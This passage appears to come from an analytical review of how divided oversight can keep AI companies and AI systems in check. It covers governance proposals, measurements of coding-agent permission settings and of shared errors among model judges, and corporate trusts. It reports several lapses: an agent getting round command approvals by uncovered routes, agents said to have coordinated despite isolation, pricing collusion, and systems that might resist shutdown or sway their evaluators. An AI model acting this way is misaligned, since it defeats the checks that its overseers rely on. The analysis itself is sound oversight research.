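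LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling an AI system "aligned" because it does what humans want means little until someone says which humans. He separates three problems: the system's formal goal may not match what its principals want, the principals may be unable to see what it is doing, or it may serve some principals at the expense of others. A bank's system could pursue exactly the goal the bank gave it, in full view, and still treat applicants badly. LaCroix concludes that alignment depends on institutions that set goals, evaluate systems and let the people affected challenge decisions. Different bodies could do these jobs, roughly as a legislature, an auditor and a court do.

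*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes the most openly constitutional scheme. It treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It claims only that everyone else has to adjust to what these systems do, not that the systems are conscious. Citing Madison, it proposes dividing authority between central and local bodies. A central body could demand documents from companies and punish them, and the law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could veto the use of a system in their area.

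AI is probably not a separate power in the sense the scheme needs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list ways in which each of the four powers can check the others, but most of their examples of AI checking the others are harms, such as manipulating prices or spreading misinformation that weakens trust in the state. They also describe businesses controlling AI through ownership, training data and limits on what it can do. If a company controls its system that thoroughly, counting the two as separate powers makes authority look more divided than it is. The scheme fits better where an institution depends so heavily on an AI system that even the system's owner can't easily change or remove it.

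Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, would divide power both inside and outside the company. They want the public to be able to challenge a company's decisions about AI, which requires the ability to organize, independent information and a separation of powers. They favor many partly independent checkers over one dominant board. In one of their examples, from the drug industry, a production manager can overrule a quality manager's bad report only if the chief executive signs off. Outside the company, government customers could write public-interest terms into their contracts, and groups of people who supply data could bargain over its use.

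The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. This would separate setting goals from writing detailed rules and inspecting companies. Private regulators might be able to hire experts whom a government can't afford. But the company would choose and pay its own overseer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, so the protection would depend heavily on whether the government rechecked the regulators' work and withdrew licenses from lenient ones.

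All these proposals need more than a suitable division of jobs. The models and evidence on other kinds of oversight suggest six conditions under which dividing power protects against capture, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

### Whether the overseers want different things

Persson and colleagues found that voters gain from joint consent when the bodies involved have conflicting interests. When the agent is a company, overseers with different aims usually aren't hard to find. A regulator wants to avoid an accident, an investor wants growth, and a civil liberties group may care most about surveillance.

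Conflict between overseers doesn't guarantee that the public interest wins. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a nonprofit board meant to hold its for-profit business to a public mission. In late 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors objected, staff threatened to resign, and Altman soon returned while most of the board left. The board and the investors wanted different things, but the company could not easily do without its investors and staff. Cohen and Suzor add that the board never gave clear, persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. The outcome alone doesn't show whether reversing the dismissal helped or harmed the public.

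When the agent is an AI system, its developer can deliberately create a conflict, for example by rewarding one model for finishing a task and another for finding faults in that work. Madison had to hope that office-holders would be ambitious in useful ways, whereas a developer can choose what to reward. The result may still differ from what the developer intended because, as LaCroix points out, nobody can specify a goal completely.

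These opposed models could help against a system that hides its mistakes, but they do not protect against the developer or an insider with access to both, who could rewrite the models' goals. To protect against that person, someone else would have to control at least one of the models.

Giving overseers opposing aims also does little about incompetence. Kolt argues that AI agents often cause harm because they can't do the task, for example when a customer service system gets an unfamiliar question and misstates the company's policy. A second overseer with opposing aims helps only if it knows the right answer.

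### Whether anyone can refuse

Many bodies that advise AI companies can object to a decision but can't block it. Axon, which makes tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology. Many of the board's members resigned in 2022 after the company failed to consult them about plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. A veto would have given them an alternative to resigning.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a similar weakness in the European Union. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law exceeds the EU's proper role, the European Commission must review the proposal but can still keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it, saying that it lacked support in the Council, where national governments vote. If so, the parliaments succeeded only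 because a body that could block the proposal agreed with them.

Requiring the consent of others may offer little protection when one insider holds most of the votes. Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, ran the company while holding shares with extra votes and controlling three board seats. The board reduced his control only after a series of scandals culminated in 2017. Cohen and Suzor say that several leading AI companies also give founders or executives special powers to outvote ordinary shareholders.

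Consent is easier to enforce for AI systems, because a developer can build one that can't send money or change a program until a person approves. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, asked its user before each action, though its makers planned to drop this requirement for most actions as the project advanced.

Their plan is understandable, because requiring several overseers to consent can block harmless actions. If three overseers must all approve each action, and each wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones independently of the others, together they will block about 27% of harmless actions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of the same problem in institutions, where "committees proliferate but decisions stall". A company that thinks its rivals are ahead may also abandon a cautious plan.

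People may also give up their right to refuse, one lawful step at a time. Rost describes legislatures that give an AI system responsibility for new areas because it performed well in one, or that approve, after a crisis, actions it took without permission. The voters Forteza and Pereyra describe likewise removed checks to get a reform they wanted, and they might have been right to do so.

The three overseers would wrongly block fewer harmless actions if only decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse needed their consent. If just 20 of the 1,000 harmless actions needed it, they would block about five.

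Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also propose that an AI system's authority should expire unless someone renews it. If three bodies must all agree to renew it, any one of them can end the system's authority, whereas any one could keep it going if all three had to agree to end it. Under the renewal rule, a company that wanted to keep a profitable system in use would have to win over all three bodies instead of only the easiest one. The drawback is that a rival, or a government with a grudge, could end a useful system by winning over just one.

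### Separate information and shared mistakes

A developer knows more about its system than any outsider, so an outside overseer may end up relying on the developer's own tests. Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture applies here almost unchanged.

Public agencies that use AI can have the same problem internally. Britain's welfare department used an automated system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, claimants had no meaningful way to contest this, because the staff they dealt with relied on the system's output. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, also went wrong, but evidence of its failures came from many sources. Before a royal commission examined the scheme, Cohen and Suzor note, there had been individual complaints, a whistleblower, news reports,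 class actions, and investigations by the ombudsman and several parliamentary inquiries.

An AI system can be easier to observe than an official. Kolt notes that developers can make it keep detailed records of everything it does, and can read the intermediate steps it takes to reach a decision. But nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether a system's account of itself is accurate, so overseers who all read the same account could make the same mistake.

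Suppose three overseers check an AI system for faults, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If each misses 10% of faults, independently of the others, all three will miss a given fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a misleading record, defeats all three on 5% of faults. On the other 95%, each still misses 10% independently. The share of faults that nobody catches is

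0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as many as before. Each overseer is also slightly worse than before, missing 14.5% of faults in total, but this makes little difference. If each one's total stayed at 10%, all three together would still miss 5.0%.

Adding a fourth overseer of the same kind would lower the figure only from 5.1% to 5.0%, while making the shared cause half as common would lower it to 2.6%. Someone with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it on a new source of information, such as direct access to the system for outside testers.

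Adding overseers helps even when they share a weakness. In the example, one overseer alone misses 14.5% of faults, and using three removes almost two-thirds of those misses. The benefit of having AI models check each other depends on how similar their errors are, which researchers can measure.

### Whether the overseers collude

An AI company could win over its auditors by the same methods as any other company, such as buying consulting services from a firm that also audits it. Cohen and Suzor recommend limiting the other services that AI auditors can sell to a company they audit, as many countries already do for financial auditors.

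AI systems may also learn to cooperate in ways nobody intended. Kolt describes AI agents for competing online shops that learn to keep prices high. A system can also create other AI agents to help it, and it isn't clear whether these should report to that system or to the person it works for. A system that chose its own checkers would violate Madison's advice that departments should have little say in appointing each other's members. The law usually forbids human agents from delegating their work without the principal's consent, except in emergencies, and a developer could apply the same rule to AI.

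Tirole's remedy for bribery, a reward for honest reports, works badly with AI because it requires a supervisor who wants money. A developer could train an AI overseer to value its own resources. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency is meant to resolve.

Developers have more control over the conditions an AI overseer works in than governments have over those of human inspectors. In experiments with people, collusion became easier when the same participants met repeatedly. A government can't stop two inspectors from becoming friends, but a developer can try to run two models with no way to communicate and start each task with fresh copies that have no memory of the last one.

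Isolating two models from each other prevents them from colluding, but it works less well if they are copies, because both might respond to the same fault in the same way and let it pass. The models would therefore also need to differ from each other. Isolation doesn't protect against an insider who controls both models, since the insider doesn't need them to collude.

### Who can punish an overseer

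An overseer who faces no consequences for careless work may become careless. But a company that controls an overseer's post can also punish the overseer for doing the job well. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in 2022 after the company changed owners. Such boards can fail for reasons other than inconvenient advice. Google closed an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members.

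Someone other than the company therefore needs the power to dismiss its overseers. Cohen and Suzor suggest that the law could require companies to have certain safety posts, that shareholders or independent committees could make the appointments, and that whistleblowers should have legal protection. These measures would make it harder for a company or an insider to remove a critic, but they might not stop a government from doing so, since fixed terms did not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal.

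Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on an AI overseer. Its owner can retrain or replace it, but Kolt points out that switching off an AI system may be costly if a business depends on it, and that a capable system might resist. Training an overseer to value its own freedom, so that the threat of losing it could deter misconduct, would also give it a reason to resist.

A more practical answer is to punish the people and companies responsible for the software. A firm that sold a bank a defective AI overseer could have to pay damages and lose customers, which would give it the incentive that the software lacks, as long as someone discovered the defect. In Gujarat, detection required a second team to measure the same chimneys again. If the defect leads to a rare disaster, it may be discovered too late for the threat of punishment to help much. And when the government is the party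 trying to take control, it also decides whom to punish.

### Whether the overseers can understand what they judge

The other five conditions are of limited use if no overseer can tell good work from bad. Overseers already face this difficulty with human experts, but AI may make it much worse. Three legal scholars quoted by Kolt describe a "basic tautological challenge" in asking people to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance".

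Rost considers an extreme case, in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution holds a limited public office, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty. He assumes that people can suspend or abolish the office and must renew it regularly, and that the system at least tries to do its job. He then asks whether the arrangement could meet six standards: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience.

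In ordinary institutions, a failure on one standard needn't spread to the others, and the checks within a standard can compensate for each other. For example, a central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's governors and refuse to reappoint them. These checks work because the legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If they lost that ability, the previously independent checks would fail together, because legislators couldn't assess the bank's explanations, wouldn't know which answers to believe and would have no good basis for replacing anyone.

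Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all depend on this ability, so a large enough gap in capability would undermine all three at once. The other three standards come under strain for other reasons. Resilience, for example, suffers because so much depends on one system.

In the example with three overseers, a gap in capability would be a very large shared cause of missed faults. If the share of faults that none of them can understand rose from 5% to 40%, about 40% of faults would get past all three, however honest they were and however much their interests differed.

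A critic could object that Rost's conclusion follows from his choice of standards, since he took them largely from theories of democracy in which citizens must be able to follow their rulers' reasons. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for real institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This only partly answers the objection, because it shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman system could have met them.

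Rost's system also holds public office, whereas most proposals for AI oversight concern systems that work for a company and have no authority over the people who check them. He thinks the same pattern applies wherever a system's abilities grow faster than people's tools for interpreting it. That is plausible, but his argument is a prediction and includes no measurements of how large the gap has to be.

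It may be possible to close part of the gap. Rost distinguishes a system that people can't inspect from one they couldn't understand even if they inspected it fully. The workings of COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime, are hidden because its developer claims them as a trade secret, and disclosure would fix that. Regulators could probably understand most of what AI companies keep from them today if it were disclosed. A regulator with more staff and better access can therefore narrow the gap considerably when the company is the threat, but access may not be enough when the threat is the AI system itself. Rost accepts that his assessment would change substantially if better research tools made such systems understandable.

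Overseers can also judge results without understanding how a system produced them. If a girl cuts a cake and her brother chooses first, he only has to see which slice is bigger. After canceling exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. People didn't need to follow the calculations to object, and their outcry forced the government to return to teachers' assessments.

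This works best when results appear quickly and are hard to fake. Rost warns that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. It might also change events so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it.

AI models could also do the checking, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous. They could keep up with a system that acts too fast for people to follow, but they are open to the same failures as that system, and people who trust them may stop checking for themselves. Rost thinks several systems checking each other could reduce the danger of relying on one. People would still have to judge whether the checkers were doing their job, so they would need some tests with known answers, such as faults they had planted themselves.

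Rost also suggests limiting such a system's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Lending is a better candidate than treaty monitoring, because a bank finds out within a few years which borrowers repaid. But it doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so overseers would still see only some of the system's mistakes.

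## Measurements on AI systems: divided permissions and shared errors

Researchers have begun to measure two of the six conditions in AI systems: whether anyone can refuse an action, and whether the overseers make the same mistakes. Others have tested whom an AI system obeys when its principals disagree. Most of this work appeared in 2026 as preprints, before peer review.

### Counting who has to take part

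A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs on someone's computer. Its settings determine when the user must approve an action, but the settings' names can mislead. A "planning" setting might block the agent's file editor but still let the agent delete a file by running a command. The preprint *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what can actually happen under each setting and who has to take part.

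They start from a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome they find the *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups of participants who can bring it about and can't spare any member. Participants may be people or AI models. Chen and colleagues call all of them "principals", including the assistant that does the work, so they use the word more broadly than economists do. They then calculate three scores:

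- *System Authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that the participants can bring about.
- *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest coalition, counting only the outcomes that are possible.
- *Principal Authority* belongs to one participant. For each outcome, the participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The result is the average over the whole list.

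Suppose the list has three outcomes: editing a project file, which a coding assistant can do alone; deleting a file outside the project, which it can do if the user approves; and reading the password file, which nobody can do. Two of the three outcomes are possible, so System Authority is 0.67. The smallest coalitions for those two outcomes have one and two members, so Authority Separation is 1.5. The assistant's own score is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.50, and the user's is (0 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.17. The table shows what happens if the owner changes one thing.

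| Change | System Authority | Authority Separation | Assistant | User | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | – |
| Stop asking the user | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | – |
| Add a second assistant with the same permissions | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Add a model that must approve every action | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Adding a second assistant doesn't increase separation, because either assistant can act without the other. Chen and colleagues call this replication. Adding a model that must approve every action raises separation by 1, because each outcome then requires one more participant, although the system can still do exactly what it could do before.

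### What the settings of three coding agents change

Chen and colleagues scored 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI) against a list of 599 outcomes. They inspected the agents' source code and ran experiments in simulated environments with invented data. The table gives the main results.

| Setting | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Authority Separation |
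|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, second model approves | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default plus model reviewer | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" plus model reviewer | 552 | 1.99 |

Codex's "full access" setting mainly removes the approver and adds only two outcomes. Under the other two settings, 279 outcomes need someone else's consent, and Codex can bring about only 53% of the list alone. With full access, it can bring about the whole list without approval.

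OpenCode's planning setting changes even less. It blocks the main agent's file editor, but the agent can still run commands or hand the job to another agent that can. Gemini's planning setting stops the agent from running commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Gemini's model reviewer is the clearest case of separation without loss of ability. In the "Yolo" setting, the user has to confirm only seven of the 552 outcomes. With the reviewer switched on, all but 11 of the outcomes need its approval, and those 11 finish before they reach the reviewer. The assistant's score falls from 0.92 to 0.47 and the reviewer gets 0.45, but the system can still produce all 552 outcomes.

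In Codex, the model that approves actions can also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, so it is more than a checker.

Codex and OpenCode inspect certain commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found that the assistant could sometimes avoid some of these approvals by reaching the same result in a way the inspection didn't cover. Codex also runs programs inside a sandbox that limits what they can reach, so the assistant still needed approval to delete files outside the project. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the assistant could delete those files without approval. If the researchers missed other ways to avoid approval, the true separation is lower than they reported.

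The scores also weight every outcome equally, regardless of its importance or frequency, so reading a public file and wiping a disk could count the same.

### Why another approval may not be another check

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, so Gemini's separation score would rise by the same amount even if the reviewer approved everything or was a copy of the model it was checking. A copy would probably miss the same harmful actions, so its approval would add little protection.

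People aren't reliable approvers either. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for the finding that users accept most of the permission requests they see. In Schikora's bribery experiment, requiring two officials to agree made favors more common. The number of required approvals shows how many participants could refuse, but a record of their mistakes is needed to tell whether they would refuse the right things.

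### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It used existing multiple-choice results for 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. To exclude agreement on correct answers, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

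On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

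Random guessing is a low standard, though. Exam-writers choose tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met would also agree more often than chance. The study is better evidence for the relative finding, that accurate models resemble each other more than weak ones do, than for any absolute level of similarity.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate résumés, and simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the harm done by shared mistakes.

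Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested what similarity does to oversight. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has four options. Two independent models would agree on the correct answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A κ of 0 would mean they are no more alike than independent models, and a κ of 1 would mean they always agree. Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly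 favor different answers still count as similar.

Nine models then acted as judges and marked written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although their true scores on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. A reviewer that resembles the agent it checks is therefore likely to be too lenient, even if the two come from different companies.

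They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. But the trend is a correlation, and nobody has yet tested what changes when a model is made less similar to others without also being made worse.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

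If one reviewer is unreliable, a developer might ask several models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this adds, using a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

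The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. If the judges had made their errors independently, with the same individual accuracy, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the first test. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but with independent errors the expected number would be less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

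The answers counted as correct in these tests were the majority opinions of 100 people, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible reading that most people rejected. Picking the best judge is also easier after seeing the answers than before. Several of the models Kohli used, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, preprint) tested newer models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the table gives results on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were small.

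| Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of three models from different companies was the most accurate and the least independent. Its models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Buying oversight from a second leading company may therefore protect against mistakes less than it seems to, though it could still help against a company that wants to protect its own product.

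Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent votes but not the best decisions. On a second set of 300 pairs, from a test of safety judgments, the mixed panel did come first, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models. That gap is only about ten pairs, so it could be due to chance. Independence is worth having, but the formula can't be used to work out how much accuracy a developer should give up for it.

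Errors in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and three good judges otherwise make independent mistakes 5% of the time. When the key is wrong, judges who answer correctly are all marked wrong together. Each judge would then seem to be wrong about 8% of the time, much like the judges in the third row, and the correlation would be 0.33 even though the judges shared no blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key hardly changed the correlation among open-weight judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few errors in the key matter less.

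The cause of the remaining similarity is unclear. Training judges on preferred answers, a common type of further training, slightly reduced the correlation between small models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model. It lists several possible reasons, including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but cannot distinguish between them.

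All these tests use exam questions, résumés or pairs of answers. Catching an AI system that hides its mistakes is a different task, and models' errors could be more or less correlated there. Models can also fail together by cooperating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated during an evaluation.

### Whom an AI agent obeys

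An AI agent may get instructions from the company that deploys it, from its user, and from documents or programs it consults. Developers usually want it to put the company first, then the user, then everything else. In the preprint *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models follow this order. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions each, reviewed the scenarios, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

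In one scenario, the agent had to name some data fields. It had five conflicting instructions on capitalization and punctuation, one each from the deploying company, a settings file, the user, a program's output and a saved note. The model in this example followed the instruction in the program's output, which should have had little authority.

The order of the instructions often mattered more than who gave them. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The company's policy came first in the conversation, and every model in the Qwen family disobeyed it in most conflicts with a later instruction. OpenAI had trained its open-weight models to respect the ranking. They sometimes took no action, but when they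 acted, they mostly followed the policy.

Laddha and colleagues also moved the company's policy from its official place to an ordinary user message, keeping the same words and adding a label saying where they came from. In tasks that involved choosing a program or writing a file, every model then obeyed the policy more often, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Giving each instruction an explicit priority number didn't fully solve the problem, since no model followed even a two-level ranking in as many as 95% of replies.

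This behavior is very different from that of Bernheim and Whinston's agent, who weighs what every principal offers. An outsider who can place text where the model gives it most weight could direct it without offering anything. The principals might not notice, because fewer than 3% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged. However, most of the scenarios concern small matters such as file names, and the models tested don't include the leading commercial ones.

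*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including commercial ones. In its scenarios, several users with different ranks share one agent, which is told that the higher rank prevails. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. Models followed instructions much less well when users disagreed, and leaked more private information as conversations went on. The systems had no separate place for each user, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests into a single user's message with names attached. This may partly explain the results.

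Models may also favor whoever is talking to them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two older models disputes between two parties and changed only which side the user claimed as their own. It reports that the average effect on GPT-4.1 was large enough to move the model's chance of backing a given side from about 1% to 99%. If a bank wrote the question, a model with this bias would be a poor judge between the bank and a loan applicant.

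A developer can bias its system without contradicting any user's instructions. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. A test of whom the system obeys when instructions conflict would miss this bias.

### Software designs that borrow the idea

Several authors have proposed building separation of powers into AI systems, but their proposals have much less evidence behind them than the measurements above. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, describes a design in which one layer of software proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues the permission. He states that the work has not been peer reviewed, and he reports no empirical results. The design's targets, such as fixing faults in under a minute, are left for later tests.

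*Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) starts from the problem that an agent subject to a veto may still control what the overseer gets to choose from. An AI adviser could show a customer three funds that satisfy the bank's rules and leave out a cheaper one that also does. A reviewer who checks only the funds on the list would find nothing wrong. Similarly, in Robinson and Torvik's model, a president who made every proposal could get his way even though the legislature had to consent.

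Their design therefore takes the choice of options away from the agent that does the reasoning. The two authors, who work for the bank Santander, tested their own design in simulated financial decisions. They report that the agent could no longer fix the outcome with certainty, though some options still won much more often than others. They assumed that agents would not collude.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) includes separation of duties in a system for approving the documents that AI agents rely on. The experiments show that the system avoids out-of-date documents and finds the same ones each time, but they don't test the approval rule. That would require planting bad documents and checking whether a second person's consent kept more of them out.

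## Who oversees AI companies in 2026, and how independent the overseers are

By the end of 2026 the leading AI companies had several overseers, but the companies had created or invited most of them, and few had any legal power. As with the regulators of reactors and oil rigs, their independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, what they are allowed to see and what they can stop.

### Anthropic's trust

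Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that directors of such corporations still have most reason to please shareholders, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

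In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees elect their own successors. This broadly follows Madison's advice that each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others.

Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors by itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect another three, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must agree to that person's appointment or removal. If the trust and the founders disagreed, each side would have chosen three directors, and the seventh, whom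 both had accepted, would break the tie. The trust's hold on a majority is therefore weaker than NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) suggests when it reports that the trust appoints four directors.

The trust's power helped Anthropic's founders gain influence over the board's nominating committee. Because the trust can elect most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that nominating committees must be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

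The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trust objected to the release of a model, it would have to persuade the directors or start replacing them, and the company might release the model before that worked.

The founders can also get rid of the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, NPR reports, dissolving the trust required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. If each founder independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only 21% of the time, but their decisions are unlikely to be independent because their interests are similar. Each owns shares worth more than $20 billion, so a 10%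 fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $2 billion.

Employees also have a lot to lose, since about 5,300 of them hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of $44 million each. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the OpenAI staff who pressed for Sam Altman's return in 2023 also held valuable equity.

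No public dispute has yet tested the trust. The law professor Stavros Gadinis believes agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model in 2026, when the company thought it was ahead of its rivals. This is weak evidence about what the trust could do if the founders disagreed with it.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Since a reorganization in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it formally has more control than Anthropic's trust. But the Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after the reorganization, so it gains financially when OpenAI's value rises. Nearly the same people also sat on both boards, so a director who approved a decision at the company might later have to review it for the Foundation.

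The Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the Foundation, can delay a model's release until OpenAI meets its safety criteria, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported this power in 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* complains that the committee didn't stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution. The committee doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it approved those features or never considered them.

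OpenAI has itself postponed at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. The company was also under public pressure because its executives were about to meet President Trump, so it is hard to tell how much internal checks contributed to the delay.

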